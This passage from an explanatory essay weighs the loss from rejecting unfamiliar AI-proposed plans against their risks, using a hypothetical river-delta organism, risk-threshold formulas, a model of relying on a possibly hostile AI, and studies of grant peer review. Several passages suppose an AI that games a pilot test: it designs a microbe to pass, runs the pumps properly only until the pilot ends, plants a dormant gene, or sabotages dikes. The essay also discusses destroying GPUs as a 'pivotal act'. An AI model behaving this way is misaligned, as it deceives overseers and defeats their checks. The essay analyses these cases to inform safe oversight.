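The evaluator also needs to know how reliably the pilot detects failures. Crews could check by adding something mildly harmful to part of the lagoon without telling the people who monitor it. Like planting bad plans among those a panel reviews, this tests only for harms that somebody has thought of.

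### What a pilot cannot settle

Some harm takes longer to appear than the pilot lasts. Suppose half of the ways the organism could fail take more than five years to show, and the pilot detects 90 percent of the others. The pilot would then detect only 45 percent of all failures, too few to justify a release. A thirty-year pilot would detect more, but it would leave only twenty years to benefit, reducing the possible gain from 40 billion dollars to 16 billion. Crews could speed up some effects by keeping the lagoon warm so that the microbes multiply faster, but this would not make a fish population age faster.

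Other harm appears only at full scale. Suppose the strain occasionally produces a mutant that no longer needs the nutrient. If the full project covers 10,000 times the area of the lagoon and would produce one such mutant a year, the lagoon would produce one every 10,000 years. A five-year pilot has a 0.05 percent chance of producing one, while fifty years of the full project would almost certainly do so. Fish might cope with sticky silt in one lagoon by spawning elsewhere, but have nowhere else to spawn once it covers the delta. People can enlarge the project in stages and watch for trouble, but each stage is harder to reverse than the one before.

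Sometimes even the first step is irreversible. If crews tested the original organism in the lagoon, a flood could carry it into the river, where it would survive. With a 1 percent chance of such a flood and a 20 percent chance that the organism is harmful, the expected loss is 0.8 billion dollars, nearly as much as the pilot costs. A trial in the open river would release the organism, so the evaluator has to decide without a trial there.

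The hardest case is a plan that behaves differently when people test it. This can happen by accident, for instance if the microbe produces a toxin only in water saltier than the lagoon's. The AI could also have designed the strain to behave that way, or it could control the nutrient pumps and run them properly only until the pilot ends. If every harmful version passes the test and safe ones still fail 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the plan is harmful from 20 to almost 22 percent. Varying the salt and temperature in the lagoon would reveal some harmful behavior that depends on conditions, and having a human crew run the pumps would prevent the AI from misusing them after the pilot. Neither measure would reveal a gene that stays inactive until someone adds a particular chemical to the river years later.

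## What is lost by rejecting unfamiliar plans, and when the loss is acceptable

People cannot run a safe pilot of every bold plan, so a conservative screen will reject some plans that would have worked. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much people could gain or lose from the plan and how safe the alternative is.

### How unlikely a disaster has to be

Suppose a bold plan gains 10 if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails, while a familiar plan reliably gains 2. If *p* is the probability that the bold plan fails, it is better on average when

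$$10(1-p) - 1000p > 2, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{8}{1010} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The bold plan is worth −0.1 on average if its chance of failure is 1 percent. An evaluator who cannot rule out a chance that high should therefore refuse the plan.

That advice is for an evaluator who wants the plan to be worth taking at every plausible value of *p*. Someone who thought 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely could average them to 0.55 percent and accept the plan. But that average deserves little trust when the plan is unverifiable, because the 0.1 percent figure usually comes from the same models that may have missed the danger. Experience would be better evidence, though people would need about 377 comparable projects without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold.

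### How safe the alternative is

The calculation so far treats the familiar plan as perfectly safe. Suppose instead that it leaves a 1 percent background risk of losing the same 1,000, and that the bold plan would remove this risk. The familiar plan is now worth

$$0.99\times2 - 0.01\times1000 = -8.02,$$

and the bold plan is better whenever *p* is below about 1.8 percent. In general, if the bold plan gains *G*, the familiar plan gains *g*, a disaster costs *L* and the background risk is *b*, the threshold is

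$$p^* = \frac{G-g+b\,(L+g)}{G+L}.$$

When *L* is very large, each percentage point of background risk that the bold plan removes raises the threshold by about one point. In this example, removing one point of risk raises the threshold as much as doubling the plan's gain from 10 to 20.

In the delta, the organism was worth releasing if its chance of failure was below about 9 percent. Suppose the dikes also have a 5 percent chance of collapsing over fifty years, a collapse would cost 400 billion dollars, and the new land would prevent it. The threshold then rises to about 14 percent. An evaluator who studies the organism for months but never considers how the dikes might collapse could easily make the wrong choice.

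A background risk affects the threshold only if the bold plan removes it. If the same 1 percent risk remains whichever plan people choose, the threshold stays at 0.8 percent. Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 percent chance that the AI is hostile and would hide a fatal flaw in either plan. People who refused the organism would give up its upside and avoid its accidental failures, but they would still face the risk of sabotage, because the AI could put the flaw in the dikes.

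### Where a cautious person would rely on an AI

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies the choice between trusting and ignoring an AI that may be hostile. In its model, a designer decides which patients get a treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps, but not which patients. An AI with more data can identify the patients who would benefit, but it may be trying to do as much harm as possible.

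The designer can limit the AI in two ways, by fixing the share of each group that gets the treatment and by restricting how much the data reveal about individual patients. Each arrangement has a best-case payoff, when the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as the restrictions allow, and a worst-case payoff, when the AI is hostile and the data suit its purpose. The designer maximizes

$$\eta \times \text{worst case} + (1-\eta)\times\text{best case},$$

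where η is a number from 0 to 1 that measures caution.

At Fudenberg and Liang's distrust point, the designer ignores the AI and treats either every patient in the group or none, so the best and worst cases are the same. At the reliance point, the designer lets the AI choose as many patients as an aligned AI could choose well.

Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of a group. Ignoring the AI means treating nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the AI has unrestricted data and chooses which 4/9 of the patients to treat, the payoff is 4/9 if the AI is aligned and −4/9 if it is hostile. With a weight of η = 5/8 on the hostile case, the weighted payoff is −1/9, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Changing the share of patients treated doesn't help, because with unrestricted data any gain in the best case comes with at least as large a loss in the worst case.

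Restricting the data helps. Suppose the designer removes enough detail that at least a third of any set of patients the AI can single out would benefit, and lets it choose only 1/6 of the group. The best case is then 1/6, the worst case is −1/18 and the weighted payoff is 1/36. The AI can still learn that a patient is certain to benefit, but it cannot learn that a patient is certain not to, because a hostile AI would select those patients for treatment. For treatments that help most patients, the best restriction is the reverse, because the AI is useful there for finding the few who should not be treated.

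Fudenberg and Liang then consider several groups at once. The table uses the three groups from their example, and its last column follows from their model.

| Age group | Share the treatment helps | Distance from one half | Caution (η) at which reliance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 0.56 |

A designer with η = 0.8 would use the AI only for the youngest group. In general, a cautious designer relies on the AI only where existing knowledge leaves the choice most uncertain. Without the AI, the designer would often choose wrongly for those patients, so the AI's advice can help them more and does less harm if it is bad.

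### Close calls between familiar plans

This need not contradict a preference for familiar plans, which favours the cases that people know most about, because the designer in the model knows exactly how often the treatment works and is unsure only which patients it suits.

The equivalent in the delta would be a choice between two well-documented flood protection methods, raising the bank and widening the channel, if engineers' records showed that each was better on about half of the stretches of river. Letting an AI choose the method for each stretch fits both ideas, because both methods are familiar and the choice is close. The organism doesn't fit, because nobody knows how often such organisms succeed. An evaluator could therefore use familiarity to decide which plans go on the list and use the AI to settle close calls within it.

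The model also leaves out catastrophe. The worst result for any patient is −1, and a mistake with one patient does not affect the others. The designer can limit the damage by treating only a sixth of a group, but a microbe that reproduces can spread even if people release only a small amount.

Fudenberg and Liang extend the model to larger harms. If a success gains 10 and a failure loses 1,000, people should act without the AI's advice only when the chance of success is above 99 percent. But the extended ranking omits groups whose success rate is between 50 percent and that threshold. With these payoffs, the omitted range probably covers most of the bold plans that anyone would seriously consider.

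### Why refusing can be worth the price

People can often adopt a bold plan after first refusing it, but they may not be able to undo a disaster it causes. Suppose that in ten years they will know whether the bold plan is safe, perhaps from a pilot, and that switching to it then will still gain 8 in total if it is. With *p* = 0.5 percent, taking the bold plan now is worth 4.95 on average, and keeping the familiar plan for good is worth 2. Waiting is worth 7.97 on average, more than either.

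People should therefore accept less risk today if they can switch later. In the table, any background risk occurs during the ten-year wait, and adopting the bold plan now would remove it.

| | No later chance to switch | Chance to switch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan is safe | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Familiar plan has a 1% background risk | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Waiting is worth this much only if people learn something in the meantime. If they will understand the organism's effect on fish no better in ten years than they do now, they have only postponed the same decision. Fudenberg and Liang suggest a related extension of their model, in which early reliance on an AI reveals whether it is aligned but risks early harm. But a hostile AI could behave well in the early tasks, just as it could during a pilot.

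A disaster can also take away later opportunities. If the delta becomes uninhabitable, its people lose the benefit of every plan they might have adopted afterwards, and the figure of 1,000 should include that loss. This matters most when people face many such choices. Someone who accepts a 0.5 percent risk of ruin every year has a 39 percent chance of ruin within a century, even if each gamble looked good on its own.

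### Are cautious plans powerful enough?

Yudkowsky, who first described conservative plans, doubts that checkable plans could deal with the danger he worries about most. He thinks several developers will soon be able to build an AI that could kill everyone, so somebody must stop them all. He calls an action that could do this a pivotal act, and his usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems.

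MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky that he last updated in 2025, argues that no plan for a pivotal act can be both sufficient and checkable. If people could carry one out with what they already know, they would not need the AI. A plan that goes beyond their abilities must use facts that the AI has discovered and they have not. People who lack those facts cannot work out what the plan will do, especially since its effects pass through a world that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, that person could not see why the air comes out cold. (A familiarity screen in the thirteenth century would have rejected every air conditioner.)

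The threshold formula shows why someone very afraid of AI might still accept a dangerous plan. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky would count it as success to have an AI that can carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing a billion people. That is far above a threshold of 0.8 percent, but if the background risk is 50 percent and the bold plan removes it, the threshold in the earlier example is also about 50 percent.

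However, this argument gives no reason to approve any particular plan. People who cannot check a pivotal act cannot tell whether its chance of failure is 5 percent or 95 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem is beyond current methods, and he does not recommend trusting the AI. His argument is a strong objection to the claim that conservative screening would be enough in such an emergency, but a weak objection to using it for floods.

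### Competitors who do not screen

One developer's caution may achieve little if others are careless. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do so. He therefore describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a developer who uses AI only for safe tasks does nothing to stop the next one from causing a catastrophe.

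Mowshowitz finds the short deadline the least convincing step. The leading group might depend on an insight it never publishes, or on skills others cannot easily copy, and either could give it a much longer lead. He also has some hope that an easier pivotal act exists, since the people who have looked for one may share blind spots, and anyone who found one might have good reason to keep quiet. A longer lead would leave more time for slow, checkable work, although he still considers the danger unacceptably high.

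Having careless competitors is not enough reason for a developer to drop the screen. Suppose five competitors each carry out a plan with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would affect everyone. The total risk is 4.9 percent, and a sixth developer who does the same raises it to 5.9 percent. Competition justifies a bold plan only if the plan would stop the competitors or protect people from them. Otherwise, it justifies an agreement among all six to screen their plans.

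Commercial pressure works against such an agreement because disasters are rare. A company that takes a 0.5 percent risk of disaster every year has a 95 percent chance of getting through a decade without one. During that time, it collects the larger gains while its cautious rivals lose customers. If a disaster would mostly harm other people, the company may leave that harm out of its calculations.

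### How much better than human planning?

Trusted people could have proposed every plan that passes a screen for familiar plans, so one may also ask why anyone needs the AI. With normally distributed scores, as before, the best of ten proposals in an ordinary design competition averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages 2.67. The quantilizer's advantage is therefore 1.13 standard deviations, and less than that in true value if the scores contain errors.

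Searching much harder among familiar plans adds little. A quantilizer that draws from the top millionth of proposals would reach 4.95 standard deviations, less than twice as high as with *q* = 0.01, but its limit on hidden harm would be 10,000 times weaker. So a moderate screen gives up only a modest gain among the plans that engineers might propose. The complaint that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative concerns these ordinary gains. Most of the potential loss is in plans like the organism, which no engineer would propose, so people can't estimate it from the engineers' distribution.

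### Whether modest improvements add up

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in 2022. He thinks people probably could evaluate an AI's most valuable contributions, such as alignment research, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also rejects the idea that everything depends on one pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects AI systems to be useful for this work before they are able to take over.

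Christiano's point about evaluation applies to much of engineering. Most people could not design a better flood gate, but they can watch one open and close. The point applies poorly to the organism, because the easy check would come after its release. Nor does it imply that experts are good at judging ideas on paper. In the study of research ideas discussed earlier, reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher on effectiveness until someone carried them out. Christiano's argument is strongest where people can split a task into pieces that each produce a visible result before anything irreversible happens.

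His point about gradual progress depends on having enough time. Suppose the dikes halve the delta's flood losses, and each later improvement, such as a better flood forecast or a cheaper gate, removes a tenth of what remains. After sixteen improvements, losses would be down by 91 percent, slightly more than the organism is expected to achieve. At one improvement every two years, this would take 32 years. That wait may be acceptable for a delta that already has working dikes, but the improvements would come too late if the delta were going to be submerged within two years.

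The improvements also carry risk. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk over sixteen is about 1.6 percent, but people see the results of each one before they start the next. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how early AI becomes useful and how well people can judge its work, and neither question depends much on these risk calculations. The loss from refusing bold plans is acceptable to someone who expects years of useful, checkable help from AI, but not to someone who expects a sudden emergency.

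### How expert reviewers treat novel proposals

The best measurements of what is lost through caution come from research grants, where experts must choose among proposals whose results nobody can know in advance. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition at an American medical school for ideas about hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

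Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by having a librarian assign each proposal standard keywords from a medical index, then calculating what share of the proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in published research. After they adjusted for topic, format and the author's publication record, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

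The size of the penalty is uncertain. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true difference could easily be zero. The adjusted figure comes from 689 scores, but those scores cover at most 72 proposals, and novelty varies only between proposals. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments are sound because adding more of them generally made the estimate more negative. An earlier version of their paper describes the penalty in more modest terms, with an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowering a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places in a list of 150.

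The researchers could not observe how good the proposals were. They think reviewers misjudge ideas outside their experience, but they do not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If so, the low scores would be correct, and rejecting those proposals would have lost nothing.

Reviewers' scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for the rest. Reviewers disagreed widely about proposals of every kind, so a screen based on disagreement would not have singled out the novel ones.

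### Later evidence on risk and novelty

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) used different methods and found a similar penalty in renewals of US National Institutes of Health grants. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. By all four measures, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

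The European Commission set up the European Research Council specifically to fund risky, pioneering work. Even so, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025) reports a penalty for applicants with a record of highly novel research, including those whose past publications were excellent. The study measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers, not their proposals, so reviewers may have been reacting to the applicant as much as to the plan.

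Such scores may partly reflect how reviewers weigh risk. In an experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), scientists read mock comments on proposals that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the scientists' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Averaging the scores can add to the effect. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually take a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. An idea that two reviewers love and one hates can therefore lose to an idea that all three find fairly good.

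### How far grant review carries over

Christoph Riedl, one of Boudreau's co-authors, told Times Higher Education that their findings apply to almost any field where people decide how to allocate money. Reviewers of AI plans may well have the same habits, but these would do much less harm in that setting than in grant review. A failed grant usually wastes little besides the money. If a bold project gains 10 when it works and loses 1 when it fails, while a safe project gains 2, the bold one is worth funding at any failure probability below 73 percent. With a possible loss of 1,000, the limit was 0.8 percent. Agencies also fund many projects at once, so one great success can make up for dozens of failures. The people of the delta can't offset a failure this way because they have only one delta.

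It is also unclear whether reviewers would penalize novelty in an AI's plans. In the earlier comparison of research ideas, experts found the language model's ideas more novel and still expected them to be more effective. Fluent writing might hide difficulties that reviewers would notice in a human's rough draft.

If experts already mark down unfamiliar plans, a screen that also penalizes unfamiliarity would count the same concern twice. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking experts separately how much a plan would gain if it worked and how likely it is to fail, both of which the threshold calculation needs. Grant reviewers often combine their judgments into one overall score. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento et al., 2025) describes a registered field experiment on whether different ways of scoring can reveal reviewers' aversion to risk.

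Rejections can also change what people propose later. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* found that unsuccessful applicants cut back on highly novel work, perhaps because they had learned that it was less likely to be funded. An AI trained on a screen's decisions would probably also learn to avoid unfamiliar plans. After a few years, it might stop proposing organisms, and the evaluator would see a list of sensible dikes with no sign that anything was missing. The people of the delta could guard against this by keeping some requests for bold plans out of the training data and filing the rejected plans. If another delta later tries something similar, they can compare its results with their own to find out what they lost by being cautious.
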